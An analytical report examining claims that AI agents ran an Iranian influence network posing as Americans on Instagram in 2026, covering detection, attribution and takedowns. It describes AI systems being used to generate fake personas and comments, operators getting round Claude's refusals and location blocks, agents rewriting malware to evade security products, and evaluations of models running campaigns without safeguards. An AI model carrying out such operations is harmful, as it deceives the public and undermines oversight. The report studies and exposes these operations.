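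The operation ran with very little supervision, and Anthropic calls it semi-autonomous. But its programs repeated the same steps whatever happened, so it was closer to a scripted bot than to an agent. An agent running Dana's account would make more of the choices. For example, it might read the morning's news, pick a hospital closure in Toledo over one in Texas, make an image and post it when the night shift ends.

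In most of Anthropic's cases, people controlled the message. For example, an operator in Kenya chose the topic, talking points and hashtags, then asked Claude for 50 tweets at a time that would look like spontaneous public comment. The operator used the same method to advertise shops.

This is the only stage at which Meta confirms that the Iranian operators used AI, and it confirms only that AI generated some of the content. That could equally describe the work of an AI agent or of a person who asked a chatbot for captions and pasted them into Instagram.

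Agents have the clearest advantage over scripts when replying, since a reply has to fit what somebody else has just written. Automating replies is also risky, because a strange answer to a reporter could expose the whole network, while a bad joke on a meme page does little harm. The Iranian operators contacted journalists and politicians to ask for collaboration, and they may have preferred to write those messages themselves. Public evidence doesn't establish whether they did.

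### Coordinating accounts and adjusting to results

Ordinary software can coordinate accounts by giving each one a message and a time to post it. Agents can also share a plan through common files, as they did in the MEK-linked operation. According to Anthropic, this shared memory let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. But the operation still had human reviewers, who passed material up to managers, and a committee that approved it.

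Adjusting to results is the stage with the least evidence of autonomy. None of Anthropic's nine influence cases clearly shows agents changing a campaign's message in response to its results. The Malaysian platform had dashboards that tracked the likes and views its fake accounts generated for each politician, but a person set how many artificial views a politician should get. One request was for a million views for the prime minister.

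AI agents can do something similar in hacking. The same report describes Russian spies whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised their malware, and rewrote it until the products no longer did. That task has a clear test of success, which an influence campaign lacks. Likes are easy to count but don't show that anybody changed their mind, so an agent told to maximise them might only learn to write funnier posts.

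There is no public evidence about either stage for the Iranian network. The accounts worked together, but an AI agent could have coordinated them, or people could have done so by sharing a spreadsheet or talking to each other. They also built an audience before they pushed political subjects harder, but a human operator could have planned that from the start.

### Why operators choose open-weight models

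The main attraction of an open-weight model is that its developer can't easily cut the operator off, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Times, according to Al Bayan. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown cited scale and the ability to pass for human users, according to The Jerusalem Post, but any agent has those advantages, including one built on a closed model.

Anthropic's cases show how much a developer can hinder operators who use its model. The Bangladeshi operator went through 29 Claude accounts. Claude refused several of the Malaysian operator's requests, including one involving a document it had identified as political defamation, and the operator had to negotiate softer wording. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location. But they repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were,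 which helped Anthropic link them to three state propaganda institutions. Anthropic would not have seen those details if they had used a model running on their own machine.

Refusals are probably a bigger problem for an agent than for a person using a chatbot. A person can rephrase a refused request or write the text themselves, but an agent working unsupervised may abandon the task. If it is running fifty accounts, all fifty may stop posting.

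Open-weight models also have drawbacks. The operator has to rent or buy computers, set up the software and fix it when it breaks, and the model is usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. Iranian operators evidently didn't always think this was worth it. A small operation needs good English more than it needs automation, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that one Iranian operation using ChatGPT had seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles.

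Anyone can download Chinese models, as an Israeli company did, so their use doesn't imply that China was involved. In The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026), researchers at Vanderbilt University warn that China won't need to run its largest influence operation because "the world will download it". Their argument is about the spread of Chinese models in general, and it isn't evidence that Beijing had any part in what Iranian operators did with one.

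### Three better documented cases

Former employees of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, founded IntelEye, the Tel Aviv firm that told the Times about its own agents. The Jerusalem Post reported that the agents were based on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, and that they ran about 1,000 accounts, the only ones that worked among the 10,000 IntelEye had bought. The agents used the accounts to comment on posts and boost engagement, but co-founder Maor Sellek said they were not very successful.

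Going by Sellek's numbers, the accounts seem to have limited the project more than the AI did. The platforms may have closed the other 9,000, or the seller may have delivered bad ones. Meta had similarly written in August that platform defences remained a bottleneck for AI-enabled operations and that human, technical and organisational limits still held back full automation.

Sellek also said that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns" and that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Netanyahu, which fits a test with no political aim but also a client who wanted Israelis to argue more. A company accused of manipulation has reasons to call its work research and to play down its effect, but much less reason to invent the agents, so that part of Sellek's account is fairly credible.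 The people who read the comments before an election could not have known they were part of an experiment.

The Israeli network in Meta's August report was larger than the Iranian one and much more automated. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, and about 32,500 followed its Pages. Meta believes the operators worked for several paying clients. They attacked candidates before France's municipal elections, posted partisan material in Togo and Gabon, and aimed a small cluster of bots at New York's mayoral campaign.

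The network's AI-written comments appeared under posts by its own main accounts. This is easier than talking to strangers, because the operators controlled the posts and the comments didn't have to persuade anyone, only make a page look busy.

Meta discusses the network under the heading "Industrialized AI Workflows" and says such systems suggest a move from AI as a tool for making content to "AI as infrastructure". It doesn't call the system an agent or say that a model chose the targets or planned the campaign. It also doesn't name a company, so it is unclear whether IntelEye, the second Israeli firm in the Times report or somebody else was responsible.

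The third case involves GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese state. In 2025, Vanderbilt researchers obtained leaked internal documents from the company. According to a Lawfare podcast with two of the researchers, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, GoLaxy used tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model to create personas that adapt their messages to an audience. The documents also show profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

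GoLaxy has denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. GoLaxy allegedly used its personas to defend the national security law imposed on Hong Kong in 2020, and again before Taiwan's election in January 2024. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, so R1 can't have powered either campaign. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) links R1 to GoLaxy's public-facing AI platform, not to the personas. Profiles of American politicians don't establish that GoLaxy ran accounts in the United States. The documents are better evidence of what a Chinese contractor wanted to build, and perhaps sell, than of what agents had done by then.

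### What experiments show

Researchers have also tested agents directly. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network where some language-model agents pushed a campaign and others behaved like ordinary users. They compared three arrangements, the simplest of which gave the campaign agents only a common goal. In the second, the agents also knew who was on their side. In the most structured, they could discuss strategy and vote on it.

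When the agents in the simulation had more structure, their messages were more alike and they amplified one another's posts in a more coordinated way. Telling the agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as letting them deliberate and vote, so an operator might not need an elaborate command system. But every user in the simulation was a language model, and real users would be harder to predict. A real platform would also be trying to find the network.

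Anthropic tested whether a model could plan and run a whole campaign without a person prompting it. In an update on its election safeguards, the company reported that its latest models refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards were in place. Without them, only two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the evaluation, describes two test scenarios, with models scored on the average share of 70 success criteria they met in each. Even without safeguards, Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It was weak at managing personas and networks and at coordinating content delivery.

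Stronger models have come out since, so these results don't describe what agents can do in late 2026. They are more relevant to the first half of the year, when the Iranian accounts were active. Because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, an agent based on a downloaded model would probably have been worse than Mythos Preview at running a network unaided. It could still have written captions and replies, with people or ordinary software handling much of the rest. That would fit the Times's description of the campaigns as crude, but it fits less well with the claim that agents did nearly all of the work, unless the operators had built a lot of software around the model.

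### The evidence for and against agents in the Iranian case

The claim that agents ran the accounts rests mainly on what officials and researchers told the Times. Iranian state bodies were also clearly interested in the methods. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report used Claude to design systems of personas and schedules for amplifying posts, which an agent could later run. But one of the groups, based in a seminary in Mashhad, ran a "content factory" with dozens of activists who repackaged official material under assumed identities. That group used AI for planning and drafting, while people did much of the work that agents supposedly did in the American campaign.

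Meta's report gives reasons to doubt that AI agents ran the Iranian network. It attributes only some of the network's content to AI, and its example of automated operations is the Israeli network. The report also says Meta had not seen agentic AI used extensively at scale, but this is weaker evidence because the remark comes from a chapter on AI and security and also covers hackers and scammers.

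Meta doesn't mention automation in the Iranian case, which is some evidence against it, because two of its nine case studies do describe automation. One covers the Israeli network, and the other covers a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria whose accounts posted identical stories in very quick succession. If the Iranian accounts had behaved like that, Meta would probably have said so. However, an agent that opens Instagram a few times a day and writes something new each time might look much like a person, so Meta could have removed such a network without knowing what was running it.

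The network's small size is another reason to doubt that it needed agents. If each of the 35 accounts posted one meme a day, and each meme took ten minutes to make and post, one person could do the work in just under six hours a day. At the same rate, IntelEye's 1,000 accounts would have needed about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. An operator with 35 accounts wouldn't need agents the way IntelEye did, but might still use them to avoid hiring someone who writes good American English or to test a system before expanding it.

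Recorded Future notes that Iran's internet blackouts have left large gaps in what outsiders know about its AI capabilities, so little can be concluded from the lack of other evidence from the country. The company was nearly certain that AI had improved Iran's tactics, but found that it had not changed the basic strategy.

### How the officials and Meta could both be right

The officials may have known more than Meta. The best evidence of an agent is on the operator's side, in the instructions given to the model, the record of its steps and the software that connects it to the accounts. An intelligence agency that got into the operator's computers could read all of this, while Meta could not. This would explain why Meta never mentioned agents and why the officials gave no proof, since publishing it could reveal how they got it.

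Agents may also have run accounts on platforms Meta doesn't own. People could have managed the Instagram meme pages while agents commented on X or TikTok. Based on the follower figures, the accounts on those platforms could have had very few followers, but an account that mostly replies to other people doesn't need many.

Or a few agents may have been running the Instagram accounts all along. A handful could manage 35 accounts, and Meta might not have counted that as extensive use even if it had known about the agents.

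Another possibility is that press reports merged separate campaigns. Later coverage includes a clear example. Fialkov (2026), in *סוכני AI של דיפסיק* ("DeepSeek's AI Agents"), writes that Iran, China and the Israeli companies all used agents based on DeepSeek, but the Jerusalem Post connects DeepSeek only with IntelEye. Something similar could have happened earlier if officials knew that Iranian operators were using agents somewhere, and reporters looking for a concrete example turned to the network that Meta had just described. The details about followers, personas and memes would then be accurate, and so would the claim about agents, but they would describe different operations.

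The simplest explanation is probably that a small number of agents worked under human direction, since it doesn't require either the officials or Meta to be wrong. In that case, "nearly the entire process" overstates what the agents did, or at least leaves out the people who directed them. But the possibility of merged campaigns is hard to dismiss, because the published descriptions of agents at work are mostly general or about IntelEye, while the details about the Iranian accounts closely match a report that never mentions agents. Officials could resolve much of this by releasing a short extract from an Iranian agent's instructions and the name of one account it ran.

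## How was the network found, tied to Iran and removed?

Meta found the 35 accounts through an internal investigation, linked them to people in Iran and removed them. It announced this on 27 August 2026, three weeks before the New York Times reported what US officials had told it about an Iranian campaign. Neither Meta nor the officials have given an exact date for any earlier event.

### The order of events

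| Date | Event | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Operators open or buy the accounts | Creation dates, sellers |
| First half of 2026 | The accounts are active, according to The Express Tribune and Al Bayan | First and last posts |
| Unknown | Meta investigates | What prompted the investigation and how long it took |
| By 27 August | Meta removes the accounts | The date |
| By 27 August | Meta gives information to US law enforcement | The agency, what it received and what it did |
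| 27 August | Meta publishes its report, and Axios covers it | Account names and sample posts |
| By 18 September | US intelligence agencies and outside experts trace the campaigns | Which agencies, when and how |
| 18 September | The Times publishes its article | The evidence for agents and for state backing |
| By 16 October | X suspends 13,000 accounts it links to Iran, China and Russia | How many were Iranian, and whether any belonged to this campaign |

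Meta says its report covers actions taken "primarily in the first half of 2026". If it removed the network in that period, it waited between two and eight months to tell the public. Meta used to publish reports more often. Its list of past disclosures (Meta, 2024) includes a report on coordinated inauthentic behavior for almost every month of 2020 and 2021, and a broader threat report each quarter from 2022. In 2026 the threat reports came out on 11 March, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and on 27 August. On the old monthly schedule, the reporters and politicians the operators were contacting might have been warned within weeks.

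The order also affects how many independent sources there are. Meta says so when someone else leads it to a network, as it did when it credited OpenAI in the case of the fictitious Russian think tank. Here it credits only its own investigation, so it probably didn't start from a government tip. Meta then shared information with law enforcement, and some of it may have reached the officials who spoke to the Times. If so, what they knew about the accounts would partly come from Meta, even if their evidence of agents and state backing came from elsewhere.

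### How platforms detect such networks

Meta says it identified the networks in its report through "behavioral signals, technical indicators, and network analysis". Behavioural signals are patterns in what accounts do, such as when they post and whom they follow. Technical indicators include the internet addresses, devices and phone numbers behind the accounts. Network analysis uses both to work out which accounts belong together. Meta hasn't disclosed which signals exposed the Iranian accounts.

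An investigator is looking at the Instagram account of a supposed graphic designer in San Diego. The designer always connects through an internet address owned by a hosting company, which rents out computers in data centres. This is slightly odd, because most people connect through a home broadband or mobile provider, but many Americans use privacy services that have the same effect.

The investigator then checks when the designer is active, which is from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. San Diego time and almost never on Fridays. In summer, those hours are 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Tehran, where Friday is the day of rest. The designer could have another reason for keeping these hours. But the same phone is also used to log in to the account of a student in Atlanta, and that account has the same recovery phone number as the account of an activist in Washington. The investigator has now linked three people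 who supposedly live in different cities. Repeating the search from each new account can uncover the rest of the network.

Combining signals makes it practical to find fake accounts. Suppose a platform checks a million genuine American accounts and 35 fake ones, and that all the fakes and 1 per cent of the genuine users use hosting addresses. A search for those addresses returns 10,000 genuine users along with the 35 fakes. Suppose the fakes also share devices with accounts that claim to be in another city, and that one in a thousand genuine users does too. A search for both signals returns about 10 genuine users and the 35 fakes, so more than three quarters of the results are fake. A real search could return more genuine users, because people who use privacy services may also be more likely to run several accounts.

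None of this depends on what the accounts write. A language model can give the designer perfect English and a convincing opinion about San Diego rents, but the phone still connects the designer's account to that of the student in Atlanta. Meta makes a similar point about fraud, saying its investigators couldn't have found a stockpile of dormant accounts by reading posts, because the accounts hadn't posted anything.

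Operators know this, and some try to keep their accounts apart. Meta describes one Iranian network aimed at Africa that used "clean" devices to reduce such overlaps, and another, aimed at Azerbaijan, that gave each of its brands separate operators and devices. Doing this properly is expensive, because an operator with 35 accounts needs 35 phones or convincing imitations of them, 35 phone numbers and 35 sets of addresses. The operator must also never log in to the wrong account.

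Links to past operations can also help expose a network. The Record reports that Meta disrupted an Iranian network in late 2025 after detecting it through coordinated behaviour and links to Iranian operations it already knew about. The network had appeared on Facebook and Instagram only that summer. Links to earlier campaigns may arise when operators reuse a phone, a contractor or a habit.

### Does detection still work against AI?

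Meta says in its August report that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations" because AI can't entirely hide the signals they rely on. A good argument supports this claim, but Meta's evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

The evidence for the claim is that Meta caught the networks in its report, all of which used generative AI. But a platform can report only what it caught. Meta's report would read the same whether there were nine AI-assisted networks on Facebook and Instagram, in which case it did very well, or ninety, in which case it missed most of them. The think-tank case also weakens the claim, because Meta needed OpenAI's help to find that network, and OpenAI couldn't have helped if the operators had run an open-weight model privately.

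Outsiders could roughly estimate how many networks Meta misses by comparing its findings with those of researchers working separately. If researchers found 10 networks on Instagram and Meta had already found 6 of them, that would suggest Meta catches about 60 per cent. If Meta had found 40 in total, there would probably be about 67 altogether. The 60 per cent figure would be too high if the researchers had used leads from Meta, as they often do, or if both tended to find the clumsiest networks. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI-assisted operations.

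Outside reports suggest that platforms miss some of this activity. *Iranian content at centre of potential inquiry by Meta Oversight Board* (Combs, 2026) reports that users accused Meta in June of failing to identify Iranian "state-sponsored influence". The Oversight Board is a body Meta set up to review its content decisions. The complaint is only mild evidence of a gap, because it doesn't establish that the content was covert, and Iran also posts plenty of propaganda openly. Stronger evidence comes from X. Two weeks after X announced its large round of suspensions, ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reported that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, had found accounts from a long-running Chinese campaign posing as American voters on the platform. X may have missed those accounts, or the operators may have replaced ones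 it had closed.

AI also weakens some signs of a fake network more than others. Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* describes TikTok accounts that posted videos celebrating Iranian women. Alethea, which sells detection software, noticed that operators had created most of the accounts around February 2026 and that every video had the same caption. A language model could easily have written a different caption for each video, removing that clue. It couldn't have changed the creation dates, though an operator could have bought older accounts.

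AI agents would remove other clues. They don't have to keep Tehran office hours, and can run one account on San Diego time and another on Atlanta time. They can also give each account its own friends, interests and typing errors. But the operator still has to buy devices, phone numbers and internet addresses, which a language model doesn't make much cheaper. Agents may also leave new clues, such as answering too quickly or browsing in a way no person would.

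Meta is probably right that AI hasn't made these networks undetectable, but its evidence doesn't show how many networks Meta misses or how long they last on average before being caught. The Iranian accounts had gathered 79,400 followers by the time Meta disclosed them. Meta also writes that the period in which defenders are ahead is "real, but likely not indefinite".

### From American addresses to "actors in Iran"

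Meta says the operators used US and Canadian proxy or hosting addresses "exclusively", which fits personas who claimed to live in American cities. A proxy is a computer that passes on somebody else's internet traffic, so an operator in Tehran who opened Instagram through a proxy in Virginia would appear to be connecting from Virginia. An operator who ran the accounts from a computer rented from a hosting company in Toronto would appear to be connecting from Toronto.

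Meta has published only its conclusion that the investigation "found links to actors in Iran", without explaining how it found them. Operators often expose themselves by forgetting to switch on the proxy, so that one login out of thousands comes from their real address. If Meta means literally that the operators used proxies "exclusively", that didn't happen here. Payments couldn't have helped much either, since Meta reports no spending on advertisements. The link could still have come from traces such as an Iranian phone number, a device also used for a personal account in Iran, settings in Persian, or a connection to a network Meta had already removed. Someone outside the company may also have helped, although Meta doesn't mention it.

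That wording is cautious, and Meta is more specific elsewhere in the report. It attributes a network aimed at Moldova and the United States to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government, working with a named public relations firm. It traces another to "a Ukrainian expat in Bulgaria", and says that the network aimed at Azerbaijan had links to Azerbaijani individuals in Iran. It names no person, company or agency behind the Iranian accounts aimed at Americans, either because it didn't know who these "actors" were or because it chose not to say.

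"Links to" could also mean a less direct connection. An Iranian abroad could have run the accounts for someone in Iran, or someone in Iran could have run them for a foreign client. Neither seems very likely given the network's politics, but the French and Spanish network showed that operators do hire abroad.

### From Iran to the Iranian state

The officials went further than Meta and called the campaign state-backed. To establish that from Meta's finding, an investigator would have to identify the people behind the accounts, find out whom they worked for, and show that a government body directed, paid or supported that employer. A phone or an email address may identify a person. Contracts, payroll records or a leaked staff list may identify the employer. Proving the government's role would take something like a budget, written orders or an intercepted conversation.

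An official attribution can be much more detailed than the one in September. After the 2020 US election, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, declassified a report on Iranian interference. As quoted by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, the council judged with "high confidence" that Supreme Leader Khamenei had authorised a covert campaign against Donald Trump's re-election and that "Iran's military and intelligence services implemented it". The council kept most of its underlying evidence secret. The published accounts of the 2026 campaign don't include who ordered it, who carried it out or how confident the agencies are.

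Researchers without access to secret information have also gone further than Meta did. In March 2026, the Clemson University Media Forensics Hub (2026) published an analysis of at least 62 accounts that it tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2024, the hub had attributed a network on X to people working for the Guards or on their behalf, and referred readers to an appendix on the attribution. Other specialists can check and dispute an argument like that, which they can't do with a statement from an unnamed official.

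AI companies sometimes get evidence that platforms lack, as Anthropic did when Iranian propagandists told Claude where they worked. If the operators of the American accounts used an open-weight model, as the Times's sources said, proof is most likely to come from an intelligence agency or a leak.

The wartime internet shutdown is the one circumstantial reason to suspect the state. Anyone running Instagram accounts from inside Iran during the shutdown needed a working connection, and the simplest way to have one was with official permission. But the operators may have used smuggled satellite equipment, as some Iranians do, or worked from abroad, and Meta hasn't published dates that would show whether the accounts stayed active during the shutdown.

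The politics of the posts are weaker evidence still, since a state contractor and a group of enthusiastic volunteers might post the same memes.

Some later reports treated the question as settled before any of this evidence appeared. Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group that welcomed the removal, called the network "Iranian regime-linked" in *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026). The article otherwise follows Meta's account of the network, which doesn't mention the regime.

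### Who took the accounts down

Meta acted under its own rules when it removed the accounts it listed, and it mentions no court order or government request. Officials and researchers reportedly traced who was behind the campaigns. Despite Al Bayan's headline, no published source shows an intelligence agency closing any of the accounts. The agencies could have disrupted the operators in secret, for example by hacking their computers, but nobody has reported that they did.

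Removing accounts also doesn't stop the people behind them. Meta says disruption usually displaces threats and "rarely eliminates them", and it uses both automated and manual checks to look for operators who come back. The Russian campaign Doppelganger disappeared from Meta's platforms for over a month early in 2026, then returned with the same methods. The Iranian operators have lost the followers they worked to gather, but they keep their software, skills and any accounts Meta didn't find. Meta hasn't reported whether they have returned. If it keeps to its half-yearly schedule, its next threat report will come out in early 2027.

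X and TikTok may also have had accounts from the campaign to remove. Sunil's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026) reports that X announced the suspensions in mid-October, four weeks after the Times report. El Imparcial's *X suspende más de 13 mil cuentas vinculadas a presuntas operaciones* (2026) ("X Suspends More Than 13,000 Accounts Linked to Alleged Operations") adds that X didn't say how many accounts came from each country, and that the accounts posted about candidates and public figures from different political camps.

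Iran's share of the 13,000 suspensions could therefore be large or almost nothing. Based on Two Six Technologies' estimates of fake accounts on X, Russia and China alone could account for all of them. X hasn't connected any of the suspensions to the campaign in the Times report.

TikTok is harder to assess, partly because two companies now share the work. TikTok USDS Joint Venture took over the American service on 22 January 2026. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the joint venture removed 14.6 million fake accounts between April and June and blocked another 64.8 million spam accounts before anyone could use them. That period covers half the months in which the Iranian campaign was reportedly active. But the total is mostly useless for finding a small network, because 35 accounts would be about one in every 417,000 removed.

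TikTok's reports on covert influence operations are more relevant. TikTok (2024) introduced them in May 2024, starting with 15 operations and 3,001 accounts from the first four months of the year. The company later said it publishes monthly reports on the operations it disrupts. It says its investigators look at deceptive behaviour on the platform, activity elsewhere and leads from outside, which is similar to how Meta describes its own work.

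*Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (2026) ("A Million Banned Bots a Day, and Nothing to Show for It"), from the Russian cybersecurity news site SecurityLab, notes that these reports list countries, numbers of accounts, followers and methods, but make it hard for outsiders to tell how many people saw the posts or how long a network went unnoticed. SecurityLab's examples come from Germany and from Kazakhstan, where six accounts had almost 493,000 followers. Even an entry for an Iranian network aimed at Americans would be hard to match to Meta's, because neither the reports nor Meta name the accounts.

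Two other removals have no known connection to this campaign. The Jewish Chronicle's *TikTok removes 45,000 videos in crackdown on pro-Iran election interference* (2026) is about the election in Israel on 27 October, not the American midterms. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists the removal of two YouTube channels linked to Iran that criticised the US government in English. Those channels are closer to the campaign in language and subject, but the Times didn't list YouTube among the campaign's platforms, and nothing else connects them to the meme accounts.

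### Which US bodies dealt with foreign influence

Before 2025, four parts of the federal government did most of the work of countering foreign influence campaigns. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force investigated covert campaigns inside the United States and exchanged information with technology companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped state and local officials protect elections. The State Department's Global Engagement Center exposed foreign propaganda aimed at audiences abroad. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, combined what the intelligence agencies knew.

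The second Trump administration closed or reduced all four, or what was left of them:

- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force in a memo of 5 February 2025.
- The same month, CISA put employees who had worked on election disinformation on leave, and it stopped funding a centre through which election offices shared information about threats.
- The Global Engagement Center had already lost its legal authority in December 2024, when Congress didn't renew it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that replaced it in April 2025.
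- In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced deep staff cuts and a plan to fold the influence centre's main functions into other parts of the office.

The administration argued that these bodies had begun policing what Americans said, sometimes by pressing platforms to remove lawful posts. That concern is somewhat relevant here, because real Americans like and repost memes shared by foreign operators, and a careless investigation could easily treat those Americans as part of the plot. Critics replied that the cuts removed the people whose job was to distinguish the foreign operators from the Americans.

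Brandt, a former director of the influence centre, wrote in June 2026 that the United States "isn't well postured" to deal with foreign influence. She can be expected to value the office she led, but the handling of the Iranian case gives her argument some support. US intelligence officials publicly confirmed in August 2024 that Iran was behind a hack of the Trump campaign, as the Clemson researchers noted at the time. In September 2026, by contrast, Americans learned about a state-backed campaign aimed at them from unnamed officials in a newspaper, with no published assessment.

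Intelligence agencies still traced the operators, and Meta could still send its findings to law enforcement, possibly to another part of the FBI. But companies and universities did most of the publicly visible work. Meta and X removed accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI reported on misuse of their models, and groups such as Graphika and the Clemson hub published their own investigations. None of them can demand a contractor's bank records or intercept an operator's calls, so they have little chance of confirming on their own that the Iranian state was paying.

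## How does it compare with Iran's other operations?

Iranian operators were using AI to write posts for invented Americans at least two years before the Times report. In August 2024, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that were producing material on the US presidential campaign and other subjects, according to its *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024). The table compares that operation and five later ones with the meme network, using details from Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta's August report and OpenAI's disclosures.

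| Operation | Disclosed | Platforms | Size | Claimed identities | Known use of AI | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035 | August 2024 | X, Instagram, five websites | More than a dozen accounts | Supporters of both US candidates, a Scottish nationalist | Articles and comments | Microsoft reported some of the websites, and OpenAI connected them to the social media accounts |
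| Earlier US network | March 2026 | X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads | 302 accounts and 2 Pages on Facebook and Instagram | A political scientist, activists, a cartoonist | Profile pictures | Automated detection and an internal investigation |
| Earlier Azerbaijan network | March 2026 | Facebook, Instagram | 727 accounts, 3 Pages | Azerbaijanis, some living in Moscow | None reported | Not stated |
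| Africa network | August 2026 | Facebook, Instagram, X | 34 accounts, 13 Pages, 1 Group | Researchers, nurses, women's rights advocates | Graphics | Not stated |
| Later Azerbaijan network | August 2026 | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Telegram | 111 accounts, 7 Pages | Local news outlets | Images and videos | Not stated |
| US meme network | August 2026 | Facebook, Instagram | 35 accounts | Activists, students, graphic designers | Some of the posts | Internal investigation |
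| Bogus Bylines | October 2026 | About a dozen news and opinion sites, plus social media | 7 fake journalists, nearly 100 articles | Western freelance writers | Editing, pitches, comments | Activity on ChatGPT |

### Storm-2035 and the switch to the war

Storm-2035 is Microsoft's name for an operation behind a group of websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes how the operation used ChatGPT to write articles of 700 to 900 words for the websites and short comments in English and Spanish for its social media accounts. Between political posts, the accounts ran generic ones about beauty and fashion, much as the hypothetical Dana Whitfield joked about night shifts.

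The operation probably began before it used AI. Meta connected the operation's Instagram account to an Iranian network that Meta had removed in December 2022, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the people behind that network had almost certainly built it without ChatGPT.

The operators came back in 2025. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) says they wrote to ChatGPT in Persian and usually asked for a dozen tweets at a time. They posted these on X while posing as people in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Many of the accounts' profile pictures showed young women whose faces were hidden behind their phones, and some pictures seemed to come from Pinterest. One account that normally wrote about Scotland in English suddenly posted in Spanish about air strikes in Gaza, which OpenAI thought might be an operator's mistake. A person could easily paste text into the wrong account, though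 a badly written script could make the same mistake.

Recorded Future found that within 24 hours of the air strikes of 28 February 2026, Storm-2035 had moved from attacking the British monarchy and supporting Scottish independence to openly backing the Iranian government. One account posted an AI-generated picture of a destroyed American base. The accounts that Clemson researchers tied to the Revolutionary Guards in March, which had posed as British, Irish and Latino users, also switched to war propaganda within a day. The identities and timing are so similar that the two groups of accounts probably overlap. If they do, the Guards were behind at least part of an operation that OpenAI had called only "likely Iranian-linked".

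A quick switch like this doesn't require AI agents. An operator who asks a chatbot for a dozen tweets about Scottish independence on Friday can ask for a dozen about missile strikes on Saturday. Building the accounts takes months. In The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026), David Agranovich of Meta said that operators often need time to "pivot their messaging" and build infrastructure. Meta had not yet seen significant new campaigns tied to the war. That may be true of new campaigns, but the Storm-2035 accounts changed their message almost at once.

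Switching to the war probably made the accounts less convincing. People who follow a Scottish nationalist expect posts about Scotland, and sudden enthusiasm for Iranian missiles gives them a reason to wonder who is writing. The operators evidently thought posting about the war was worth that risk. The American meme accounts may never have made the switch, since Meta's summary doesn't list the war among their subjects.

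### The network that Meta took apart step by step

Meta removed an earlier network aimed at Americans in late 2025 and described it in March 2026. Meta's account follows the steps of the operation in order, which security researchers call a kill chain and use to find the earliest point at which defenders could stop an operation. The account is several pages long, compared with two paragraphs for the meme network, so it gives a much better idea of how Iranian operators work.

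The operators began on X in 2024, using dozens of personas that claimed to live in the United States and shared one another's posts. In the summer of 2025 they expanded to Facebook and Instagram. They hid their location with proxy or cloud addresses and may also have used devices with no link to earlier operations. A smaller, older part of the network addressed Iraqis in Arabic.

The operators then divided the accounts into two groups, which Meta calls creators and amplifiers. The creators had invented jobs, interests and life stories. One posed as a satirical cartoonist in Albania, another as a women's rights campaigner, and a third as an American with a doctorate in political science. The operators used AI to make several photographs of the same invented face. The amplifiers were simpler accounts that liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts to make them look popular. The operators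 also invented a media brand, Insighted 360.

To find an audience, the earlier network's creators reshared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian figures, added their own captions and tagged the original authors. Meta thinks they hoped real influencers would repost them. The meme accounts later used much the same tactic when they tagged journalists and politicians, so it wasn't new in 2026. It doesn't seem to have worked for the earlier network either. About 41,000 accounts followed its Instagram personas, but Meta found negligible engagement from real communities.

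After the removal, the operators quickly tried to return. They stopped building elaborate personas and opened new accounts that did little except comment. Some of these joined conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. Others posed as Americans and stayed mostly inactive, probably held in reserve.

Meta doesn't connect those reserve accounts to the meme network, although the network also posed as Americans and was active within months. Meta says it removed the rest of the returning accounts it had linked to the operation. The same people could have built the meme network with new accounts, or another Iranian group could have built it independently.

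Recorded Future treats the earlier US network as part of Storm-2035. Both were on X in 2024, but Meta doesn't use the name Storm-2035, and a fake political scientist posting about Gaza has little in common with a fake Scottish nationalist. Recorded Future may have evidence it hasn't published, or it may have combined two operations. If they were separate, more Iranian teams were at work, and it would be less surprising if one of them had tried agents.

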